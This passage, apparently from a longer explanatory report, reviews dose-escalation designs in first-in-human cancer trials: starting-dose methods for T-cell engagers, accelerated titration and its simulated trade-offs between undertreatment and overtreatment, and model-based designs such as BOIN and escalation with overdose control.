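*Industry Perspective on First-in-Human and Clinical Pharmacology Strategies to Support Clinical Development* (2024) notes that first trials of T-cell engagers are often long and include many dose levels. Cibisatamab, which targets CEA, a protein common on bowel cancers, is an extreme case. *CEA-CD3 bispecific antibody cibisatamab with or without atezolizumab* (Segal, Melero and colleagues, 2024) describes two trials that enrolled patients from 2014 to 2018. Some of its co-authors work for Roche and Genentech.

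In the first trial, fixed doses ranged from 0.052 to 600 milligrams, and the investigators set the MTD at 400 milligrams, about 7,700 times the lowest dose. Reaching the MTD from the lowest dose would take 13 escalations if each one doubled the dose, and 29 with the modified Fibonacci series. At the industry average of 9.3 weeks per cohort, that would take more than two years with doubling and more than five with the modified Fibonacci series.

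Most of this escalation was well below the doses that caused trouble. Infusion reactions and stomach and bowel problems were less common below 60 milligrams, and the investigators saw no other clear link between dose and side effects. Starting from 0.052 milligrams, it takes about ten doublings to reach 60 milligrams and fewer than three more to reach the MTD.

The highest doses were dangerous, though. One patient died after a first dose of 600 milligrams, when a swollen tumour blocked the airway. In all, three of the 149 patients in the first trial died from side effects that investigators linked to cibisatamab. That is 2 percent, about three times the rate in the NCI trials, although three deaths are too few for a firm comparison. The second trial combined cibisatamab with another immunotherapy, atezolizumab. All three patients who received 300 milligrams had serious side effects after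 their first infusion. These did not meet the trial's definition of a dose-limiting toxicity, but the investigators decided not to raise the dose further.

In hindsight, patients at the lowest doses missed little, because only 4 percent of patients in the first trial and 7 percent in the second responded. They would have missed much more if the drug had worked well, and the investigators could not know whether it would when they chose the starting dose.

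Once one trial has tested the low doses of a drug, later trials of the same drug can skip most of them. The second trial's lowest dose, for example, was 5 milligrams, almost a hundred times the first trial's.

### Attempts to start higher

Since 2023, researchers have published several ways to bring starting doses closer to useful ones. Saber, Thompson and Leighton (2024), in *Pharmacokinetic models for first-in-human dose selection of immune-activating products in oncology*, tested a simple model of how quickly the body clears a drug. All three work for the FDA. The model multiplies a target concentration by the time between doses and by the predicted human clearance, the volume of blood plasma that the body clears of the drug per unit of time. The clearance comes from animals, usually monkeys, through the formula

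human clearance = monkey clearance × (human weight / monkey weight)ᵇ.

The exponent *b* accounts for larger animals clearing drugs more slowly for their size. Small changes to the inputs noticeably change the starting dose. When scaling from a 3-kilogram monkey, an exponent of 0.85 and a human weight of 70 kilograms give a starting dose about 50 percent higher than an exponent of 0.75 and a weight of 60 kilograms.

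Saber (2023) had presented preliminary figures from this work. When the target concentration came from a suitable laboratory test, the model gave starting doses for 14 T-cell engagers that were 4 to 600 times lower than doses patients had received with reasonable safety. Poorly chosen inputs often led to doses that were too high or left too little margin, and with the higher exponent this happened for one drug even when the test was suitable.

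For 14 ordinary antibodies, the model's starting doses were safe whatever the inputs, but they were 150 to 36,000 times lower than doses already given to patients. This more sophisticated calculation had done little to reduce undertreatment. The target concentration seems to be the problem. For antibodies that release the immune system's natural brakes, the concentration that works in a dish is far below the one doctors aim for in patients.

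Saber also calculated a dose from a target concentration based on patients who had received a closely related drug. Dividing that dose by ten for safety generally left two to four threefold increases to reach the recommended dose. The table compares the two methods for three approved antibodies and gives the number of doublings needed to reach the recommended dose in each case.

| Drug | Recommended dose | Start from laboratory data | Doublings | Start from a related drug, divided by ten | Doublings |
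|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pembrolizumab | 200 mg | 0.26 mg | 10 | 16 mg | 4 |
| Cemiplimab | 350 mg | 0.054 mg | 13 | 17 mg | 5 |
| Atezolizumab | 840 mg | 0.023 mg | 16 | 6.7 mg | 7 |

The savings are large, but the method works only for drugs that have an earlier, closely related drug to learn from. Saber could not find enough closely related T-cell engagers to try the method on them. The comparison also uses drugs that succeeded, which makes a higher starting dose look safer than it would have seemed at the time.

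Drug companies are working on the same problem. *An Innovative Approach to Optimize First-In-Human Minimal Anticipated Biological Effect Level* (Zhou, Kischel and colleagues, 2024), by a team from Amgen, proposes a modified MABEL method based on the team's experience with a T-cell engager for solid tumours. Companies have a reason to favour higher starting doses, because shorter trials save them money. But another disaster like TGN1412 would cost them heavily, and FDA scientists agree that many starting doses have been too low.

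Laboratory methods can still miss harm. The target of the drug MAGE-A4-TCB exists only in humans, so its developers could not rely on animal tests. They used 21 human cell systems to find a safe starting dose, but their early skin models failed to predict how patients' skin would react.

When developers have to start very low, they can still give the lowest doses to fewer people. Komatsu and colleagues suggest accelerated titration or raising the dose within the same patient. A trial of CEA-IL2v, an antibody fused to an immune-stimulating protein, shows how few patients the low doses can require. *Immunocytokines in cancer* (Prajapati, Betts and Stebbings, 2026), by three AstraZeneca scientists, reports that the MTD was 30 milligrams, 300 times the starting dose of 0.1 milligrams. Only five of the 60 patients were in the stage that covered 0.1 to 6 milligrams, and the other 55 were in the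 stage that tested 10 milligrams and above.

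## How does accelerated titration work, and what did its designers find?

Accelerated titration gives the lowest doses of a new drug to as few people as possible. Simon and colleagues, most of them at the NCI, proposed it in 1997. According to Rubinstein and Simon's *Phase I Clinical Trial Design*, Storer had suggested in 1989 that investigators treat one patient per dose level until the first dose-limiting toxicity. Simon and colleagues added larger dose steps, an earlier warning signal, and the option of raising a patient's own dose from one course to the next.

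### The four designs

The rules depend on how doctors grade side effects. Grades 0 and 1 mean no side effects or mild ones, grade 2 means moderate, and grade 3 is dose-limiting. The top category, "unacceptable", combines grade 4, usually life-threatening, with grade 5, death. Simon and colleagues grouped mild side effects with none because in people this ill it is hard to tell whether a slight abnormality comes from the drug or the cancer.

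They compared a standard design with three accelerated ones:

| Design | Patients per dose level at first | Step size at first | What ends the fast phase | Can a patient's own dose rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard) | 3 to 6 | 40 percent | There is no fast phase | No |
| 2 | 1 | 40 percent | First DLT or second moderate side effect, in first courses only | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | About 100 percent | Same as design 2 | Yes |
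| 4 | 1 | About 100 percent | First DLT or second moderate side effect, in any course | Yes |

Design 1 is the 3+3 design with equal steps. Rubinstein and Simon explain that the team dropped the modified Fibonacci series because they saw no real justification for it. The "doubling" in designs 3 and 4 means taking two 40 percent steps at once.

When the fast phase ends, two more patients join at the dose that ended it, and the trial continues under the rules of design 1. The team chose to wait for a second moderate side effect because a single one may have nothing to do with the drug.

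A separate rule governs changes to a patient's own dose. If a course causes no more than mild side effects, the patient gets a higher dose in the next one. A moderate side effect keeps the dose the same, and a dose-limiting one lowers it by one level. In the fast phase of designs 3 and 4, each increase doubles the dose, but reductions are always a single 40 percent step.

Dancey, Freidlin and Rubinstein (2006), in *Accelerated Titration Designs*, make one more safeguard part of design 4; the 1997 paper had only suggested it. After the first moderate side effect, doubling continues only if two other patients have taken the same dose or a higher one without a moderate or worse reaction.

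### An example trial

To illustrate the rules, Simon and colleagues simulated one trial using design 4 and estimates from a real trial of the drug chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide. In the simulation, each dose level is 40 percent higher than the last, and a new patient joins at the start of each course.

Patient 1 starts at level 1, has no more than mild side effects, and moves to level 3 and then level 5. Patient 2 joins at level 3 while patient 1 is taking the second course, and patient 3 joins at level 5. Patient 4 starts at level 7 and moves to level 9 for the second course, which brings the trial's first moderate side effect. The dose therefore stays at level 9 for the third course. The extra safeguard would change nothing here, because patients 3 and 5 are taking level 9 at the same time without trouble. The fast phase ends when patient 6 has the trial's second moderate side effect, in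 the first course at level 11.

Level 11 is 29 times the starting dose. Five patients started below it, whereas design 1 would have needed 30, three at each of ten levels. Dancey and colleagues give the same one-to-six ratio for the low doses in their example.

From level 11, the trial moves up one level at a time, with three patients at each level. At level 15, two of six patients have a DLT in their first course, one of which is grade 4. Three more patients start at level 14 and have no DLT in their first course, and the trial ends after 26 patients. The recommended dose is level 14, which is 79 times the starting dose.

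Over three courses, a patient's dose can rise only twice, so nobody can end up on more than about four times their first dose. If the trial starts very low, raising a patient's own dose does little for the earliest patients. Even with two doublings, patient 1 finished on about a twentieth of the recommended dose.

### The toxicity model

Records of past trials show only what happened under the rules those trials followed. To compare other rules, Simon and colleagues needed a model of how patients react to a dose. For patient *i* in course *j*, they calculated a toxicity score,

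*y*ᵢⱼ = ln(*d*ᵢⱼ + α*D*ᵢⱼ) + βᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

Here *d* is the dose in the current course and *D* is the total dose from earlier courses. The number α sets how much the earlier doses still matter. If α is 0, they don't matter. If α is 0.24 and a patient takes 100 milligrams in each of three courses, the third course acts like a dose of 148 milligrams, which is 100 plus 0.24 times 200.

β is the patient's sensitivity, which stays the same throughout the trial, and ε is random variation from one course to the next. Both follow bell curves, with standard deviations σ_β and σ_ε. A score above the threshold *K*₁ means a moderate side effect, above *K*₂ a dose-limiting one, and above *K*₃ an unacceptable one. In a first course, where *D* is zero, the chance of a DLT or worse follows the same bell-curve formula as in the overshoot examples, with *K*₂ as the mean *m* and √(σ_β² + σ_ε²) as the spread *s*.

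The team fitted this model to each of 20 phase I trials of nine drugs by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that made the recorded side effects most probable. For each of the 20 sets of values, they simulated 1,000 trials under each design, with every patient staying for three courses of treatment.

The 20 trials differed widely in how low they started. The dose that gave an average patient an even chance of at least a moderate side effect was about 3 times the starting dose in one trial and about 500 times in another. In six trials it was 100 times or more. Design 1 needed more than 55 patients on average for six of the 20 sets, presumably the same six. Much of the average savings therefore came from trials that started far too low.

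### Results

The table shows the average number of patients per simulated trial, grouped by the worst side effect each patient had in three courses. The numbers with moderate side effects come from subtracting the other groups from the total.

| Design | All patients | None or mild | Moderate | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Share with grade 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 23.3 | 9.2 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 18 percent |
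| 2 | 24.4 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 38 percent |
| 3 | 20.7 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 53 percent |
| 4 | 21.2 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 45 percent |

All four designs identified the maximum tolerated dose about equally well, which makes sense because they all use cohorts of three to six patients near that dose.

Simon and colleagues count patients with no more than mild side effects as undertreated and those with grade 3 or 4 side effects as overtreated. Design 4 has about 18 fewer undertreated patients per trial than the standard design and about 2.1 more overtreated ones, or almost nine fewer undertreated patients for each additional overtreated one. Design 3 has one fewer undertreated patient than design 4 but nearly two more overtreated ones, and the team saw no real advantage in it.

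The nine-to-one ratio looks better than it is because design 4 enrols about 19 fewer patients, which accounts for almost all of the reduction in undertreatment. The number of patients with at least moderate side effects is between 16 and 17 under every design, so the accelerated designs do not bring more people up to doses with a noticeable effect. They reach those doses with fewer patients, more of whom have severe side effects.

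For someone deciding whether to join a trial, the percentages matter more than the counts. The chance of having no more than mild side effects falls from 58 percent under design 1 to 23 percent under design 4. The chance of a grade 3 or 4 side effect rises from 18 to 45 percent, and the chance of grade 4 alone rises from 5 to 15 percent. A patient who wants the best chance of an active dose might accept the added risk, but a consent form that mentioned only two extra overtreated patients per trial would be misleading.

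### Raising a patient's own dose

The team also simulated the accelerated designs without letting patients move to a higher dose between courses. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of raising individual patients' doses from the effect of small cohorts and dose doubling. The table shows the change in the average number of patients per trial relative to design 1.

| Design | Undertreated, own dose cannot rise | Overtreated, own dose cannot rise | Undertreated, own dose can rise | Overtreated, own dose can rise |
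|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −13.0 | 0 | −15.4 | +1.8 |
| 3 | −16.8 | +1.5 | −19.4 | +3.7 |
| 4 | −16.3 | +0.8 | −18.5 | +2.1 |

Most of the reduction in undertreatment comes without raising any individual patient's dose. Without such increases, design 2 has 13 fewer undertreated patients and no more overtreated ones, although slightly more of the severe side effects are grade 4. Under design 4, letting patients move to higher doses prevents about two more cases of undertreatment and adds a little more than one case of overtreatment. This is a much worse trade-off, but those two patients actually get a higher dose during the trial.

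The case for moving patients up is stronger when people differ widely in what they can tolerate. In the example trial, Simon and colleagues estimated that level 16 or 17 would suit an average patient, level 14 or 15 a sensitive one, and level 19 a tolerant one. The dose at level 19 is more than five times the dose at level 14. They concluded mainly that any single dose overtreats some patients and undertreats others. In *Dose-Escalation Trial Protocols that Extend Naturally to Admit Titration*, Norris (2025) writes that efforts in the late 1990s to tailor doses won little support, and that oncology trials still usually look for one dose for everyone.

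A mild reaction to the first course is a useful guide to a patient's next dose only if the patient reacts consistently. In 14 of the 20 fitted trials, reactions varied more from course to course than between patients. Simon and colleagues thought some of the course-to-course variation could reflect the difficulty of telling side effects from illness, in which case closer record-keeping would make the rule work better.

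Bi, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *TWICEBEE*, criticise the rule for ignoring what happens to other patients. In the example trial, after two DLTs among six patients at level 15, no more patients started at that dose. But patient 25, who joined at level 14 and had no more than mild side effects, moved up to level 15 under the individual rule and had a grade 4 reaction. Patients 24 and 26 made the same move without harm. Dancey and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which a patient can move up only after at least one new patient has tried the next dose.

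Toxicity may also build up over several courses. Only three of the 20 trials showed substantial signs of this, and it seemed to depend on the schedule. Toxicity built up with flavone acetic acid when patients took it weekly, but not in four trials with other schedules. The NCI investigators concluded that cumulative toxicity was too rare to justify a ban on raising a patient's own dose. Their evidence was thin, though, because only 9.5 percent of patients in the 20 trials had moved to a higher dose. A single trial also provides little evidence about cumulative toxicity. In the example, the true α and its estimate were both zero, but the 90 percent confidence interval extended to 0.67, higher than the value in any of the 20 trials.

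Le Tourneau and colleagues add that a trial is harder to interpret when patients take several different doses, and that rising doses can mask cumulative or delayed harm. Fitting the toxicity model at the end is supposed to deal with this, but investigators often skip it. Many also leave out increases in individual patients' doses. Of 149 trials of cell-killing drugs in Koyfman's *The Effects of Novel Design Strategies on the Risks and Benefits* (2006), 22 percent allowed them.

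The simulations may overstate both the benefits and the harms of these increases, because many real patients leave before a third course. *Phase 1 studies of the indenoisoquinolines LMP776 and LMP744* (O'Sullivan Coyne, Kummar and colleagues, 2025) reports one trial that used design 4 and another that used design 3. In both, patients completed a median of two cycles, which leaves time for only one increase. But a few increases can be enough if the trial starts close to the right dose. Le Tourneau and colleagues report that in the first trial of ixabepilone, a chemotherapy drug, every patient received the dose that the investigators eventually recommended.

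For some newer treatments, the first dose is the most dangerous and later ones are easier to tolerate. The 1997 model can't represent this pattern, because in it earlier doses either have no effect on the next dose's toxicity or increase it. Bi and colleagues designed their method for such treatments, such as CAR T-cell therapy, which uses a patient's own modified immune cells. The method begins with accelerated titration, giving every patient the same planned sequence of doses. After the first DLT, or once a set number of patients have joined, it sets the dose for each cycle using results from everyone in the trial.

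### Only larger steps reliably save time

One-patient cohorts save little time if plenty of people are waiting to join. In the simulations, design 2 cut the number of patients by 39 percent but needed slightly more cohorts than design 1. With only one patient per level, the design sometimes went past the right dose, and lower levels had to be tested again.

Designs 3 and 4 needed fewer cohorts because they skipped every other level in the fast phase. In the example trial, a patient first started at level 11 after five courses, whereas design 1 would have taken at least ten. The reduction over a whole trial is smaller because every design slows to 40 percent steps near the maximum tolerated dose. Simon and colleagues called the reduction in cohorts substantial, but Rubinstein and Simon later described the average difference as not large. They add that one-patient cohorts do shorten a trial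 if patients are scarce, because investigators don't have to wait for two more people at each level.

Design 2 therefore saves a sponsor little time unless recruitment is slow. If a team mainly wants to give fewer people useless doses, design 2 achieves most of what design 4 does, and it doesn't double the dose.

### The extra harm falls on a few drugs

The average number of patients with grade 4 side effects rose from 1.9 per trial to 3.2 under design 4, but the increase varied widely between trials. With designs 2 and 4, it was one patient or fewer in 12 of the 20 trials and more than three patients in three trials. Those three trials account for more than a third of all the extra grade 4 cases under design 4.

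The three trials tested pyrazine diazohydroxide, cyclopentenylcytosine and 9-aminocamptothecin, which all had very steep toxicity curves. For an average patient, the dose threshold for an unacceptable side effect was only 34 to 44 percent above the threshold for a moderate one. A patient could have mild side effects at one dose and a grade 4 reaction when it was doubled. In the chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide trial behind the example, the second threshold was about twelve times the first.

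The accelerated designs use moderate side effects as the signal to slow down. If a drug's toxicity rises steeply with dose, there may be no dose at which patients reliably have moderate side effects and nothing worse. Design 2 had this problem in these three trials even though its steps were only 40 percent, so smaller steps do not fully solve it. Because design 2 tested each low dose on a single patient and let patients move to higher doses between courses, investigators using it were more likely to miss the danger than those using design 1.

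Dancey and colleagues advise investigators to consider designs other than accelerated titration for drugs with steep toxicity curves, irreversible side effects or unexplained deaths in animals. They see it as better suited to a new version of a familiar drug, or to a drug whose starting dose is very low because animal species reacted to it very differently.

Investigators can also slow down before the rules require it. *A phase I and pharmacokinetic study of NK105* describes a trial of a form of the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, in which the protocol called for doubling the dose until the first grade 2 toxicity. None had appeared in a first course of treatment by 80 milligrams per square metre, but the safety committee recommended a step of about 40 percent, to 110, and the trial went back to three patients per level. *Phase I Study of Rogocekib* describes a more recent trial that was designed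 to be more cautious from the start, ending its one-patient phase at the first grade 2 event instead of the second.

### Mild side effects are not proof of a useless dose

The simulations modelled side effects but not tumour response, so Simon and colleagues counted patients as undertreated if they had nothing worse than mild toxicity. They assumed that a dose strong enough to attack the cancer would usually harm healthy tissue too. That is reasonable for traditional chemotherapy, but the simulations do not show whether a higher dose would have shrunk any patient's tumour.

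Even on a well-chosen dose, many patients have only mild side effects. The model fitted to the example trial estimated a 30 percent chance of this per course at level 16, one of the doses it suggested for an average patient. Ten of the 26 patients in the example had nothing worse than mild side effects in three courses. Two of them, patients 15 and 24, had started at the dose that was eventually recommended, yet the 1997 measure would count both as undertreated.

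The share of patients counted as undertreated can be much lower when it is measured by dose instead of side effects. Rubinstein and Simon cite a review of standard-design phase I trials at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center between 1991 and 1993, in which 23 percent of patients received less than half the maximum tolerated dose. In the simulations of design 1, 58 percent of patients were undertreated by the side-effect measure. The two sets of trials tested different drugs and may have started at very different distances from the maximum tolerated dose, so the choice of measure explains only part of the gap.

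The measure is least reliable for targeted drugs, which act on particular molecules in cancer cells. Le Tourneau and colleagues note that these drugs may work at doses that cause no significant toxicity. The measure would count a patient who had no side effects as undertreated, even if their tumour shrank.

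## Has faster escalation delivered in real trials?

In the 1997 simulations, accelerated titration cut the number of patients in a trial almost in half. Real trials show a much smaller gain. *"Classical 3 + 3 design" versus "accelerated titration designs"* (Penel et al., 2009) reviewed 270 cancer trials published between 1997 and 2008. Under accelerated titration, 46 percent of patients received less than the recommended dose, compared with 56 percent under the 3+3 design. In a trial of 40 patients, that is a difference of four. The accelerated trials tested seven dose levels instead of five, but they enrolled no fewer patients and took no less time to recruit them.

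Only a tenth of the trials, about 27, used accelerated titration, so the review could have missed a modest reduction in time or enrolment. Total enrolment is also a poor measure of the benefit, because investigators commonly treat several extra patients at the recommended dose once they have found it. A trial that treats fewer patients at low doses can therefore treat more at the recommended dose and still enrol the same total.

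The 84 trials in *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* allow a closer comparison. All were first trials of targeted drugs, and all reached an MTD. The table gives the median number of dose levels and per-trial averages for everything else. It includes the continual reassessment method, a statistical design explained below.

| | 3+3 | Accelerated titration | Continual reassessment |
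|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 41 | 35 | 6 |
| Patients | 44 | 41 | 38 |
| Patients below the MTD | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| Patients above the MTD | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| Dose levels tested | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| MTD as a multiple of the starting dose | 9 | 22 | 30 |

On these figures, neither of the newer designs spared patients from low doses. The continual reassessment method exposed fewer than half as many people to doses above the maximum tolerated dose, but only six trials used it, which is too few to rely on. Only 20 of the 84 trials reported how long they took. The median was 26 months for eight 3+3 trials and 28 months for ten accelerated ones.

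### Why the averages are hard to compare

The accelerated trials had to raise the dose further to reach the MTD, 22-fold on average compared with ninefold in the 3+3 trials. With modified Fibonacci steps and cohorts of three, a ninefold range takes five escalations and puts 15 patients below the MTD, while a 22-fold range takes about eight escalations and puts 24 patients there. A 3+3 trial covering the wider range would therefore have treated about 29 patients below the MTD instead of 20, compared with 19 in the accelerated trials. This probably overstates the difference, because a few trials with enormous ranges pull up the average. The accelerated trials tested only two more dose levels than the 3+3 trials, which would mean six extra patients under the 3+3 design, not nine. On that basis, accelerated titration may still have spared about seven patients per trial a low dose, which the raw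 averages don't show.

Other biases favour the faster designs. Investigators choose a design after seeing the animal data, and the review suggests that they probably escalate aggressively when animals show a wide gap between useful and harmful doses. If so, accelerated titration was mostly used for safer drugs. It still put about as many patients above the MTD as the 3+3 design did, and might have put more there if the drugs had been equally dangerous. The design also partly determines the ratio of the MTD to the starting dose, because a trial that overshoots and settles on too high an MTD will seem to have had a longer climb.

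A fair comparison would test the same drug with both designs, but a sponsor has little reason to pay for that. Researchers therefore rely heavily on simulations to compare accelerated titration with other designs.

### Three rival designs

The 3+3 design bases each decision only on the results from patients at the current dose. The continual reassessment method and escalation with overdose control are model-based, meaning they fit a toxicity curve to all the results as the trial goes on. The Bayesian optimal interval (BOIN) design is model-assisted, meaning statisticians use a model to set thresholds before the trial, and investigators then look up each decision in a table.

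The continual reassessment method starts with a guess at the DLT rate at each dose. In the version that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simulated, the revised rate at dose *i* is

*p*ᵢᵃ,

where *p*ᵢ is the initial guess and the exponent *a* is a single number for the whole curve. If *a* is 1, the guess stands. Fewer DLTs than expected push *a* up, which lowers the estimated rate at every dose, and more DLTs than expected push it down. The table shows an invented example.

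| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial guess (*a* = 1) | 5 percent | 10 percent | 20 percent | 35 percent | 50 percent |
| After few DLTs (*a* = 1.6) | 1 percent | 3 percent | 8 percent | 19 percent | 33 percent |
| After many DLTs (*a* = 0.7) | 12 percent | 20 percent | 32 percent | 48 percent | 62 percent |

If the target is a 20 percent DLT rate, the best choice is dose 3 under the initial guess, dose 4 after few DLTs and dose 2 after many. A DLT at dose 2 therefore also raises the estimated rate at dose 4. The team recalculates *a* after each patient or cohort and gives the next patient the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target. In principle the first patient could get the dose that the initial guess favors, but investigators usually start lower and do not skip untested doses. The trial ends after a planned number of patients,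 or when several patients in a row would get the same dose.

Escalation with overdose control adds a penalty for going too high. After each result, the model calculates how probable each plausible value of the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is. The next patient gets the dose that has a fixed chance of being above the MTD, which was 25 percent in the version tested by Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues (2015) in *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration*. This dose is well below the model's best estimate of the MTD while the range of plausible values is wide, and moves closer to it as results narrow the range. The method can choose any dose between a minimum and a maximum, so the trial needs no fixed list of dose levels.

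BOIN compares the DLT rate at the current dose with two thresholds. For a target rate φ and a lower rate φ₁ that would be clearly below target, the threshold for raising the dose is

ln((1 − φ₁) / (1 − φ)) / ln(φ(1 − φ₁) / (φ₁(1 − φ))).

The threshold for raising the dose is the observed rate that fits the target, φ, and the lower rate, φ₁, equally well. φ₁ is usually set at 60 percent of the target. With a target of 25 percent, φ₁ is 15 percent and the threshold is 0.125 / 0.636, or 19.7 percent. The same calculation with a rate 40 percent above the target gives a threshold of 29.8 percent for lowering the dose. If the observed rate is between the two thresholds, the next cohort gets the same dose. Slides on the website of Japan's medicines regulator, the PMDA, list the same two values.

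With six patients at a dose, these thresholds match the 3+3 rule, allowing an increase after one DLT but not after two. But a BOIN trial can move back up after coming down, and it continues until it has treated a planned number of patients. It then selects the MTD using the results at every dose, smoothed so that the estimated DLT rate never falls as the dose rises. In an example from the Forum for Collaborative Research, the 3+3 rule selects dose 3, with an estimated DLT rate of 20 percent and a confidence interval from 0.5 to 72 percent. From the same results, BOIN selects dose 4, with an estimated rate of 29.4 percent and an interval from 10 to 56 percent.

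BOIN bases dose decisions only on DLTs, so it can permit a dose that patients struggle to take. In the breast cancer trial *Dalpiciclib plus chidamide in HR + /HER2−advanced breast cancer*, the threshold for raising the dose was a DLT rate of 26 percent. At the highest dose, one of four patients had a DLT, a rate of 25 percent, but side effects forced all four to interrupt treatment within the first two cycles.

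### How the designs compare in simulation

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues tested these designs on three toxicity curves. In each, the third dose level was the true MTD, with a DLT rate of 20 percent. They also tested a simple form of accelerated titration that ignores moderate side effects and switches to the 3+3 rule only at the first DLT. Its steps follow the modified Fibonacci series. The table shows the results for the curve on which the MTD was hardest to identify, because the next dose up had a DLT rate of only 34 percent. The 3+3 figures are for the version that does not step back down.

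| Design | Patients | Chose the right dose | Chose too high a dose | Patients below the MTD | Patients above the MTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 15 | 37 percent | 28 percent | 50 percent | 24 percent |
| Simple accelerated titration | 9 | 27 percent | 56 percent | 30 percent | 49 percent |
| BOIN | up to 21 | 40 percent | 22 percent | 58 percent | 13 percent |
| Continual reassessment | up to 21 | 54 percent | 22 percent | 50 percent | 16 percent |
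| Overdose control | up to 21 | 40 percent | 51 percent | 24 percent | 36 percent |

Simple accelerated titration gave almost half its patients too high a dose, twice the share under the 3+3 rule. The difference in the number of patients overdosed is small, because the accelerated trials had fewer patients. Multiplying the averages gives about four overdosed patients per trial, compared with three or four under the 3+3 rule, and about three underdosed patients, compared with seven. The greater danger is to later patients, because more than half of the accelerated trials chose a dose above the true MTD, which investigators would then have taken into larger trials.

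The continual reassessment method was best at finding the right dose and overdosed fewer patients than the 3+3 rule, but it used more patients and did not reduce the share treated below the MTD. Overdose control did not limit overdoses well on this curve. But on the steepest curve, where the dose above the MTD had a DLT rate of 71 percent, it put only 12 percent of patients above the MTD.

Faster escalation could help only a little in the main comparison, because the first dose was only two steps below the MTD. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also ran the steepest curve from a starting dose three levels lower. The median 3+3 trial then grew from 12 patients to 21, and the median accelerated trial from 6 to 9, so the difference between them doubled from 6 patients to 12. The share of patients treated below the MTD rose from 50 to 71 percent with 3+3 and from 32 to 53 percent with accelerated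 titration. Both designs found the right dose about as often as before.

There is little evidence from real trials on model-based designs. *Impact of Dose-Escalation Design on the Safety and Development of Anticancer Drugs* (Nonami, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025) examined 394 trials that companies submitted to the PMDA between 2013 and 2022. Trials with model-based designs needed more patients than those with fixed rules such as 3+3. Model-based trials recommended the dose that regulators later approved in all 13 cases with a known outcome, compared with 21 of 25 for rule-based trials. If the design made no difference, all four mismatches would still fall in the rule-based group by chance about 17 percent of the time. A match also does not prove that the dose was good, because regulators usually judge the dose the company has tested.

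### The 2012 dispute with the FDA

In June 2012, the FDA rejected overdose control for a planned trial of OVI-117, a drug for advanced solid tumours, and required a form of accelerated titration. The trial could treat one patient per dose level until the first moderate side effect possibly caused by the drug, and then had to treat at least three per level. Each dose increase could be at most 100 percent before that side effect and 50 percent after it. If a third or more of the patients at a dose had DLTs, the dose could not rise, even if the model's recommended dose was higher. The FDA had accepted overdose control in earlier trials, including some with one patient per dose.

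Rogatko and colleagues ran their 2015 simulations in response. They were not neutral, because Rogatko was one of the three statisticians who introduced overdose control in 1998, and the team distributes software for it. They compared overdose control with six versions of accelerated titration and found that it usually estimated the MTD more accurately, especially when the MTD was far above the starting dose. It also gave more patients a dose within 15 percent of the MTD. They concluded that the FDA was exposing cancer patients to an inferior design.

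The safety results support the paper's case less strongly than its title suggests. The average rate of dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) was about 23 percent under accelerated titration, while overdose control aimed for 33 percent and usually came close. Accelerated titration was clearly more dangerous only when the starting dose was already the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), where the average DLT rate approached 50 percent in some versions. Those simulations assumed that the first patient had no DLT, so the second always received a dose above the MTD.

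The choice of target also affects the accuracy results. Rogatko and colleagues defined the MTD as the dose with a 33 percent DLT rate, but the 3+3 rule, which accelerated titration uses in its second phase, tends to select a dose with a rate of roughly 19 to 29 percent. Measured against the 33 percent target, a design that worked as intended would appear to have stopped too low.

The FDA also had a reason to cap the increases. The trial allowed doses from 130 to 3,500 milligrams per square metre. In the simulations, the model started with every dose in the permitted range equally likely to be the MTD, and a safe result at the lowest dose did not change that. The second patient would therefore get a dose a quarter of the way up the range, which for OVI-117 would be about 970 milligrams per square metre, more than seven times the first dose. A model can recommend a very large first increase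 even if it is cautious on average, though the actual protocol may have started from more cautious assumptions.

### What trials use now

*Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) found that 74 percent of dose escalations published between 2020 and 2022 still used the 3+3 rule. Only about 10 percent used model-based or model-assisted designs.

In the same study, 48 percent of escalations never reached a maximum tolerated dose, while the lowest dose was already too toxic in only 2.3 percent. If no patient has a dose-limiting toxicity, the 3+3 design, BOIN and a continual reassessment method that skips no doses all move up one level per cohort, so a better statistical rule saves no steps.

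Accelerated titration is more common where the right starting dose is most uncertain. Penel and colleagues found it in 10 percent of phase I trials, but it was used in 42 percent of the 84 first trials of targeted drugs. *N of 1 case reports of exceptional responders* covers 66 first-in-human studies from 2002 to 2012, of which 38 percent used it.

More recent protocols, the plans that investigators write before a trial begins, suggest a faster change. *Assessing the reporting quality of early phase dose-finding trial protocols* (Villacampa, Patel and colleagues, 2023) found the 3+3 design in 66 percent of cancer protocols posted between 2017 and 2023, and model-based or model-assisted designs in 19 percent. *Evaluating Early-Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of company-sponsored protocols from 2021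 to 2024 in which the 3+3 design had fallen to 40 percent and BOIN had reached 32 percent. Vivek Subbiah, who worked on that review, wrote in a post reproduced by OncoDaily that the share of Bayesian designs, which include BOIN, rose from 48 to 75 percent over the period.

Those 367 protocols came from the network of one American organisation, the Sarah Cannon Research Institute, according to Targeted Oncology's *A Review of Early-Phase Trial Design in the Era of Project Optimus* (2025). University trials with fewer statisticians may be changing more slowly. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Key Considerations for Improving Dosage Optimization in Oncology* (2025) still describes the 3+3 design as the one most first-in-human cancer trials use. Cho, Bok and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Phase I Clinical Trial Design of Anti-Cancer Agents*, likewise found it to be the most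 common design behind the 143 cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2024. But drugs are approved years after their first trials, so the designs behind them lag behind what investigators choose now.

### Why practice changes slowly

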